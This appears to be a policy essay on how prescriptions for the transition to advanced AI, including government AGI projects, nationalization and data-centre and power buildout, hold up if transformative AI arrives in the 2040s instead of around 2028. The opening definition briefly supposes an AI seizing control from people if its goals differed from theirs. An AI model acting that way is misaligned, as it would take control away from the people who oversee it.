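# How plans for the transition to advanced AI would change if it arrived in the 2040s

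## What a 2040s arrival would mean, and how to test a plan against it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the pace of science or by seizing control from people if its goals differed from theirs. Researchers, companies and advocacy groups have published many plans for its arrival. Their prescriptions are specific actions for a government, company or funder, such as starting a national AI project, ending chip sales to a rival, halting training above a certain size or signing a treaty. Most of the people who wrote the plans expected transformative AI within about ten years and chose actions to suit that timeline.

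If it first appears in the 2040s instead, some of those measures would still make sense, some would do harm, and some would gain value from the extra years. A reader can take this possibility seriously while thinking a 2040s date unlikely, as many of the forecasters below do. Early arrival means transformative AI before about 2030, and late arrival means transformative AI in the 2040s. The worked examples are the end of 2028, which leaves a government 2 years to prepare from the end of 2026, and the end of 2044, which leaves it 18.

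### The basic terms

Developers train a model on data and then run it for users. Both steps use compute, the computing power of specialised chips. Developers measure the total compute for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a law about "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

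Algorithmic efficiency describes how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Modest yearly gains compound into very large ones over a long wait. If the compute needed halved every year (a rate chosen only for easy arithmetic), a capability would need a quarter of its end-of-2026 compute by the end of 2028 and about 1/262,000 of it by the end of 2044.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could be short if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. A late arrival could mean close to two decades of sub-transformative AI, which has large economic and security effects but falls short of the transformative threshold.

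Forecasters also use the word "timelines" for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several, including the date on which a system with some capability exists, the date on which AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses them across such a range. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either, as NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* points out. Two people who give dates 15 years apart may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

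### The dates behind the plans

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author worked on the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had by then moved later, to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued for a government AI project, thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in March 2025 that he expected powerful AI during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

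The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with no fixed end date, which would hold until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

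Ten years ago these dates would have sounded extremely early. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that a 2016 post used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2036. People with "short timelines" then meant that it might come within 10 or 20 years, and people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come within about 30. By that usage, someone who in 2026 expects transformative AI at the end of 2044 has a short timeline. Toner also recalls that early advocates of preparation asked for safety research, international consensus and better security at AI companies because such work could take decades. An 18-year wait could be used for that work.

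### Who still expects the 2040s

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In AI Impacts' survey of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, the median was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a researcher on the economics of AI, estimated that AI would be able to take over remote work entirely in about 2045. His estimate predates almost all the evidence that follows, so it is safer not to treat it as his current view.

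The forecasters behind such dates have a poor recent record on AI capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He joined the Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally.

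This should count a good deal against the medians of 2042 and 2050, but less than the mathematics alone suggests. Todd also reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. The late medians concern AI that replaces professionals across the economy, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about test scores could still be roughly right about when that will happen.

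### The dispute of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, added to the argument for early dates. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported their central estimate that a composite of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

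The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the central claim.

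Forecasters still moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of reaching that milestone before 2029. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster capability gains within a year or two. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told NDTV that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported for the news site Defense One on experts who think it may come as soon as 2027.

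The AI Futures group is serious and revises its forecasts in public, which is useful, but its dates have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, its model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November revision followed seven months later. A government that tied its policy to the group's latest date would have rewritten the policy twice in a year.

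The sharpest dissent comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). It challenges the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI at work. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

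A gap of that size weakens the forecasts for 2027, but it does not by itself imply arrival in the 2040s. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take roughly three years at METR's original rate of one every seven months, or 20 months at the four-month rate Kokotajlo now uses. The case for a much later date also depends on the other half of Naam's argument, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a forecast about the next two decades. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, and he acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be ahead.

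OpenAI's own study supports Naam's view. On a measure similar to METR's, its researchers found only a small increase in the rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that recent gains have depended on huge investments of money and compute that may not continue. On balance, the evidence of 2026 makes a 2040s arrival less likely than it looked a year earlier, at least through slow technical progress. It does not rule one out, and a 2040s arrival could also come about in other ways.

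### Three reasons for a late date

Transformative AI could arrive late because the technology proves hard. Current methods might stall, money might run short, or AI might take far longer to acquire the last skills it needs than the first ones. In that case, nobody has a dangerous system in 2030 or 2035, and the breakthrough may come from methods that do not exist today.

AI could be slow to change society even if transformative systems arrive early. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the complexity of the real world, whose enormous inertia will delay full societal change, according to Antena 3's Romanian article *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, however well a model scores on a test. Yet a company could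 hold a system capable of taking over while employment statistics still look ordinary, and that system counts as transformative from the day it exists. Anyone who dates the arrival by changes in the economy will therefore put it much later than someone who dates it by what laboratories have built.

Finally, governments may hold development back, as in *AI 2040*, though in that scenario they delay only superintelligence. Economic output still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work. By any ordinary definition, that world has transformative AI long before 2040. To delay transformative AI itself until the 2040s, governments would need to impose a stricter halt, and impose it sooner.

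The reason for a late arrival matters as much as the date because each reason calls for different policies. If the technology is hard to build, a government can spend years on institutions with little fear of a sudden jump, but research tied to today's models may become obsolete. If adoption is slow, help for displaced workers can wait, but the leading laboratories still need security now. If governments are holding AI back by treaty, the 18-year wait lasts only as long as the treaty does. If it collapsed in 2035, developers might need only months to reach what it had forbidden, so inspectors would have to work at full strength throughout the wait.

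### What the world might look like in 2045

The most detailed comparison of arrival dates is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought, its publisher, calls a rough note. In each of its three scenarios, the milestone is fully automated AI research and development, so transformative AI would follow after a delay that depends on how fast takeoff is.

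| AI research fully automated by | Likely leader | The world at that point | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Very likely a current US front-runner | Little AI use outside software; no binding international agreements | Rapid, driven largely by software |
| End of 2035 | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | A decade of AI at today's level or better spreading through the economy | Probably slower than in 2027 |
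| End of 2045 | The US and China about equally likely | AI long built into the economy and society | Probably slower still |

China's position improves with time because the US controls the chip supply chain now, but 19 years is long enough for China to build its own. Forethought adds that a late intelligence explosion is more likely to be driven by mass production of chips, and China may expand industrial production faster than the US. Today's leading AI companies might have fallen behind other companies or a state project. People concerned with AI safety would have had two more decades to accumulate money and understanding, but they might have few good ways to spend the money if the decisive work had moved to China.

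Two arguments support the slower takeoff. First, AI can speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these loops and probably the first that AI will automate, so if an intelligence explosion hasn't happened by the 2040s, the slower loops are more likely to drive it. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly after it arrives. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning, and it may give them a long period in which to use human-level AI to work on the problem.

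Both arguments assume that the technology itself is slow. They fail if governments have held it back, because anyone who broke the agreement could then still use the fast software loop. Whatever the reason for the delay, the years before superintelligence may carry a raised risk of engineered pandemics and of war between great powers, and an 18-year wait means more years of that risk.

### Five questions for any prescription

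A prescription can fail a late arrival in several ways, and a plain verdict of "too early" does not distinguish them. Five questions do.

1. **What date did its authors assume?** Some measures follow from the date, and some would be worth taking anyway. Where the authors gave a range, the late end of it matters most.
2. **When do the costs fall?** A programme that spends everything by 2028 leaves nothing for 2044. A rule that costs a little each year costs nine times as much over 18 years as over 2.
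3. **Does the measure lose force with time?** Chips age, rivals find substitutes, and better algorithms undermine limits on compute. People also tire of rules whose purpose has yet to show itself.
4. **Can anyone undo it?** A legislature can repeal a testing law. It cannot easily take back a secret that has leaked, or dismantle an agency that has found powerful friends.
5. **Do its benefits compound?** Trained people train others. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a source of much AI safety work, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. Sustained growth at those rates would multiply its resources by between 1.2 and 1.6 in 2 years and by between 5.6 and 55 in 18.

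In *Import AI 405*, Clark ran a simpler version of this exercise on his own requests to governments. He called some of them "no regret" actions, useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040: independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at frontier developers. He thought people would regret others if they had bet on the wrong date: extreme security at laboratories, mandatory third-party testing before release, and loud public demonstrations of how someone could misuse AI.

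The five questions show why Clark divided them this way. Extreme security makes daily life miserable for a laboratory's staff and slows their work from the first day. Clark expects companies to find it too onerous and abandon it after a while, so it may be gone by the time it matters. Mandatory testing adds friction to every release, and although a legislature can reverse it, the political backlash may outlast the law. Clark had in mind the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024. A public demonstration is the hardest to take back. It may teach someone a misuse they had not thought of, and if the danger fails to appear, officials will be slower to believe the next warning. The measurement organisations do much better on these questions. They cost little at the start, and staff who learn to evaluate the models of 2027 will have a method and a record for comparison when they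 evaluate those of 2044.

Clark's sorting is open to dispute. Security for frontier developers appears on both of his lists and differs only in degree, so moderate security can suit a late arrival even if strong security does not. Chip manufacturing may not belong on the "no regret" list, since the chips of 2027 will be obsolete long before 2044, even if the skill of making them is not. His two categories also cover only the harm of a wrong bet, so they leave out measures that would be nearly useless by 2028 but very useful by 2044, such as supporting a junior politician who will hold high office in 15 years.

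A planner also cannot keep only the "no regret" list and drop the rest. Clark doubted that the requests on his list would be anywhere near enough if powerful AI came in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for planning across many dates at once. thezvi, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, rejects any plan that needs more time than that, as well as any plan with no fallback if the decisive events come later.

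## Government AGI projects and nationalization

Several writers want the state to take charge of building AGI. Some mean nationalization, in which the government owns the AI companies. Others mean something closer to a large defence contract, in which private firms do the work and officials set the goal, the secrecy rules and the chain of command. Either approach would commit a government to one enormous effort, which may not suit an 18-year deadline even if it suits a 2-year one.

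### The two proposals

The best-known account of a government AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, that an intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029, and that superintelligence would exist by 2030. He offered this mainly as a forecast, but he also called the project the only sane option and thought it better to start early than late.

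He expected the leading AI companies, the cloud providers and the government to form a joint venture rather than the state to own the companies, though he left that possibility open. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon would be roughly like that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to quit. Only the government could use the technology for military purposes, but companies could pursue civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

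In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*, the commissioners wanted the executive branch to have contracting authority and the Pentagon to treat the work as a national priority. Their recommendation gave no date for AGI and no budget, and it didn't specify who would own the program's work or how secret it would be. Racing makes sense only if AGI is fairly close, so the commissioners were assuming an early date without defending that assumption.

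Aschenbrenner was more open about how much his argument depends on speed. He wrote that regulation might be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, but that it could not cope with a year in which the situation changes every week. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenged his 2027 date within two months. A reader who agrees with Kannegieter can therefore accept most of Aschenbrenner's reasoning and still prefer regulation.

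### What the US government has done since

Aschenbrenner predicted that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028, so he could still be right. So far, the US government has taken a quite different approach.

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025, amid comparisons with the Manhattan Project. The mission, led by the Department of Energy, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In the mission's first year, the department chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The projects range from energy to biology, and the teams usually keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, declined to define success by any single breakthrough. The mission is a broad research programme,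 without the merger or central command that Aschenbrenner described.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not change who owns or controls the companies. The companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026).

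Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that its charter covers how officials learn of AI breaches and how they could respond under existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not work as a research laboratory. The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force to coordinate prosecutions.

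Public ownership has gained supporters for reasons that have little to do with when AGI arrives. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving a dangerous technology in the hands of a few very rich men. That objection would apply as much in 2044 as in 2028, but it is an argument for permanent public ownership and gives no support to a crash programme. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats demands for public ownership as a familiar reaction to every big change in communications technology.

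### Manhattan, Apollo and ITER

ITER is a better guide to a state project that runs for decades than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, which were both short. It is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building in France. Advocates of a government AGI project nearly always cite the Manhattan Project, and sometimes Apollo.

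| Project | Goal | From commitment to goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working atomic bomb | December 1941 to July 1945, about 3½ years | About $2 billion, or nearly $30 billion in 2020 prices |
| Apollo | A crewed Moon landing and return | May 1961 to July 1969, about 8 years | About $26 billion, or some $260 billion in 2020 prices |
| ITER | Ten times as much fusion power as the heating power put into the fuel | November 2006 to at least 2039, when full-fuel operation should begin: 33 years or more | Early estimates of about €5 billion have grown to more than €20 billion |

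The short projects to build the atomic bomb and land on the Moon had goals that everyone could recognise. Physicists had already split the uranium atom when the full bomb programme began, and it would be obvious whether astronauts had reached the Moon. AGI has no such test. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and, in the same order, asked for a proposed definition of the new term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Without an agreed endpoint, a project's managers can't easily declare success, and they can always claim that it is two years away.

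If AGI arrives in 2028, it is reasonable to compare a government AGI project to the Manhattan Project, because the main methods would already exist and the state would be adding money, security and urgency. If AGI arrives in 2044, even a comparison to ITER, the international fusion project, is too favorable. ITER's designers knew which physical conditions they had to reach, while an AGI project would have no comparably clear target.

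### What happens to a project over 18 years

A government AGI project that finishes at the end of 2044 needs 18 annual budgets and has to continue through four presidential inaugurations, while one that finishes by the end of 2028 needs only two budgets and can run entirely under one president. Apollo took only eight years to reach the Moon, but Congress was cutting NASA's budget years before the landing, and NASA cancelled the last three planned missions in 1970. Congress pulled the United States out of the ITER fusion project in the late 1990s, while the reactor was still being designed, and the country rejoined only in 2003.

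Genesis already faces this problem. Gil calls it "a decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. If lawmakers hesitate over $1.2 billion in the first year of a popular programme, they seem unlikely to vote for the trillions Aschenbrenner describes every year until 2044.

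Government offices change, as budgets do. The Justice Department set up an AI task force in January 2026 and merged it into the new one in October, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported. Clayton is the second person to coordinate AI policy for Trump in less than two years. After the November elections, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. A joint venture between those companies and the White House would be an obvious target.

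The longer a project runs, the more likely it also is to lose its secrets. If a project had an illustrative 10 per cent chance each year of losing its most important secrets to a spy, the chance of at least one such loss would be 19 per cent over 2 years and 85 per cent over 18. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949, four years after the first American test. An AI method stolen in 2030 might be worthless by 2044, which would limit the damage, but the project would then have spent years guarding methods that were going out of date.

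A secret government AGI project would be hard on its own researchers throughout. Someone who agreed at 30 to live under surveillance for an emergency would be 48 when it ended, and many good people would leave or never join. Those who stayed would hear less about outside research, and outsiders could not check the project's claims about safety.

The greatest technical danger is that a single project picks the wrong approach. The Manhattan Project reduced this risk by funding several ways of making bomb fuel at once, and in 1944 its scientists abandoned one bomb design after finding it would not work with plutonium. ITER had much less room to change. Its partners settled on a huge machine with the superconducting magnets of their day, and private companies have since designed much smaller reactors around newer magnets. A joint venture formed in 2027 would gather experts in today's language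 models and build everything around their methods. If those methods stall, which is one of the main ways AGI could come late, the country would have put its money and its best people into a failed approach.

The damage would be worse if the state also shut down competing projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might do so under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials and services. Officials could take the computing power needed for large training runs, in effect banning such runs outside their own project without nationalizing any company. The country would lose few new ideas if this lasted two years, but over 18 years it could suppress the research that would otherwise have succeeded.

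Control would also stay concentrated throughout that time. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitution and the courts to restrain the government better than any company's board restrains its chief executive, and he has a point on that narrow comparison. He also expects the companies to regain their civilian freedom once the world has stabilised after superintelligence. If superintelligence doesn't come until the 2040s, they would not regain it until then at the earliest. Emergency powers meant for a few years would pass to at least two new presidents and perhaps four, and a supporter of the project has to be comfortable with all of them holding those powers.

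### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it unclear whether a merger would reduce racing. Western companies would stop competing with one another, but China might respond to a single American project by speeding up its own. The effect on security was also unclear, since one project could have better protection but attract more determined attacks, and a government can help several companies protect themselves. The clearest effect was that a single project would concentrate power by removing the checks that rival developers place on one another. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging, and they thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement emerges than to push for a single project.

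A later arrival strengthens Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging Western AGI projects into one. China may be an equal competitor by the 2040s, in which case a Western merger would eliminate less of the competition. A single project would also have more time to leak secrets, and its leaders would have more time to misuse it. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a merger would reduce competition among Western companies, but this benefit matters most in the last months before a breakthrough, and a government could merge the projects then.

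### Reasons to start early anyway

The argument for a state project remains serious if AGI arrives late. If current methods disappoint and investors leave, private research will shrink, and companies will not pay for ideas that might work in 15 years. Governments sometimes fund such long-term work, as ITER's partners have done through long delays. A public project could build up security before its secrets become dangerous. It could also pay for safety research that gives no firm an advantage, and it could stop when the results looked bad because it would have no shareholders to satisfy.

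The research does need long-term funding, but because nobody knows which approach will work, modest grants to many research groups are a better bet than one central project. A large central project could also take money from those groups. Zhang notes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Whoever is right, the temptation to divert funds would be far greater with a project many times the size.

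The people behind government AGI projects say they want to be first, which is a problem for safety. The Commission wanted to race, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An agency founded to beat China would have its own reason to ignore bad results, and secrecy would let it hide them. Founding a project for a different purpose could change this, but no official proposal so far has done so.

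The argument for government control is much stronger if governments caused the delay. Someone would then have to guard the computing power and supervise whatever research remained legal, and a state body is the natural candidate. It would be enforcing a limit, probably with other countries, so it would need inspectors more than a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

### What a government should build now

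Technical staff are the best investment because they are useful whenever AGI arrives. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and warns that investing too early could be as harmful as failing to secure access to important systems. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute as an example of real analytical capacity, while many European officials still rely on outsiders to assess technical claims. Hiring two hundred specialists at a generous $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about a fifth of the Senate's draft figure for Genesis. They could also help officials judge whether a larger project had become necessary.

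Security standards remain useful if regulators raise them in steps. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. A government can require the middle levels now and have the highest ready for systems that need it. This gives everyone practice and spares companies most of the cost of the extreme security that Jack Clark expected them to abandon.

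Public compute needs more care because hardware ages quickly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory switched off its Summit supercomputer in 2024, six years after it was the world's fastest. At that rate, an 18-year programme would have to buy its machines about three times. The skills needed to use them last longer. Oak Ridge researchers have connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer code, to their newer Frontier machine. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, one of them said that some work that could have taken months or years now takes days. Aschenbrenner was dismissive of a public cloud for academics, but the idea looks more sensible if advanced AI arrives late, because it keeps people outside the big companies working on other methods.

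An older case suggests that public investment can survive a missed deadline if what it builds has other uses. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that President Wilson began a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives for the First World War. The war ended before the dam was finished, but people still wanted the electricity, and the Tennessee Valley Authority later ran the dam as a public utility.

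Finally, a government would benefit from having a legal way to take control quickly. In Aschenbrenner's account, Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in 1939, but the full bomb programme began only in December 1941, and Enrico Fermi's early research got $6,000 after months of waiting. He also cites the 2020 pandemic, when a frightened Congress found trillions of dollars within weeks. A law prepared in advance would avoid a delay like the one that followed Einstein's letter, without starting the project 16 years too soon. It could use existing contracting powers, or the "golden shares" that Kim mentions, which would let a government veto a company's decision when public safety is at stake.

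Such a law should name the events that activate it, such as proof that a foreign state has stolen a leading model or that AI is doing most of the work of improving AI. It also needs a strict limit on who can use it. Early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. If the law has to go unused for 18 years, many officials will be tempted to use it in ordinary disputes, so Congress should have to approve its use and vote again every few months to continue it.

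## Building data centers and power plants for near-term AGI

A government that leaves AI research to private companies can still help them build faster. Many plans urge governments to approve chip factories, data centers and power plants quickly, on the theory that whoever has the most compute when AGI arrives will lead. If so, a chip's value depends on when AGI arrives. Chips bought in 2027 would be nearly new if AGI arrived at the end of 2028, but if it arrived at the end of 2044, their owners would have scrapped them long before. A power plant finished in 2027 could still be running in 2044.

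### The case for speed

The US government adopted this recommendation in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which devotes one of its three parts to infrastructure. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2025), the plan criticized environmental permitting rules that "make it almost impossible to build this infrastructure" at the necessary speed, and called for faster approval of data centers and the power plants that supply them.

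AI companies wanted much the same. Two days before the plan came out, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Lawmakers at a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025) heard about Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout* (2025) reported that OpenAI then asked the White House to make electricity a national-security priority. The company wanted 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI calls on U.S. to build 100 gigawatts of additional power* (2025).

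These targets are meant for a short burst of building. OpenAI's rate would add 1,800 gigawatts over the 18 years to the end of 2044, more than every power plant in the United States can produce today. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats electricity as a way to lead in AI. But it warns policymakers not to let a severe short-term shortage distract them from older problems, such as the poor planning of transmission lines.

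### The size of the buildout

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Bank of America's estimate is $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

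Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. A one-gigawatt plant produces one terawatt-hour in about six weeks. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. The agency's November 2026 outlook projects slightly more, 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That projection would be higher still without shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment.

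### What would still be running in 2044

Alphabet reported that about 65 per cent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centers, which have lives of 7 to 40 years.

If a company buys a chip at the start of 2027 and replaces it every six years, it will install replacements at the start of 2033 and 2039, and will still be using the second one at the end of 2044. Filings collected by Hudson Labs show that Amazon has cut its estimate of how long servers last from six years to five, while Meta uses five and a half. On either of those schedules, the company would be using the third replacement in late 2044.

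| Asset finished in 2027 | Typical life | Condition at the end of 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5 to 6 years | Replaced two or three times |
| Data centers | 7 to 40 years | Building probably standing, much of its equipment replaced |
| Power plants | About 25 to 60 years, depending on type | Mostly still running |
| Transmission lines | 40 years or more | Still in use |

If all four companies divided their spending as Alphabet does, about $475 billion of this year's total would go to equipment due for retirement by about 2032. Only part of the remaining $255 billion could last until 2044. These figures are rough because Amazon also builds warehouses and the lifespans are accounting estimates. Owners can run old chips for longer, but newer chips would do more with the same electricity and space.

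Data center buildings can go out of date too. The IEA found that the power drawn by a given volume of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A full rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. A data center designed for the racks of 2027 may need new wiring, cooling and floors well before 2044. Its land, permits and grid connection may stay useful the longest.

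Electricity projects suit a late arrival of AGI best, partly because they are slow. Renewable power projects take one to five years and transmission can take three to five times longer, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. A major line started today would probably miss an arrival in 2028 but could be ready years before 2044. China's lead in electricity also matters more if AGI arrives later. China installed more solar panels in the first half of 2025 than the United States had in total, Tom's Hardware noted, and most of China's new panels should still be producing power in 2044.

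Developers in a hurry often choose the less durable option. Some are building gas plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and the IEA expects these plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. To keep the supply reliable, such a plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data center uses. If the data center closes, a plant without a grid connection has no other customers.

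### Whether ordinary demand can pay

AGI could arrive 16 years later than expected without reducing demand for AI. A business that pays for AI to write software or answer customers' questions does not need it to be transformative. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when reporting their third-quarter results. Both companies justified their spending by the growth of their cloud businesses.

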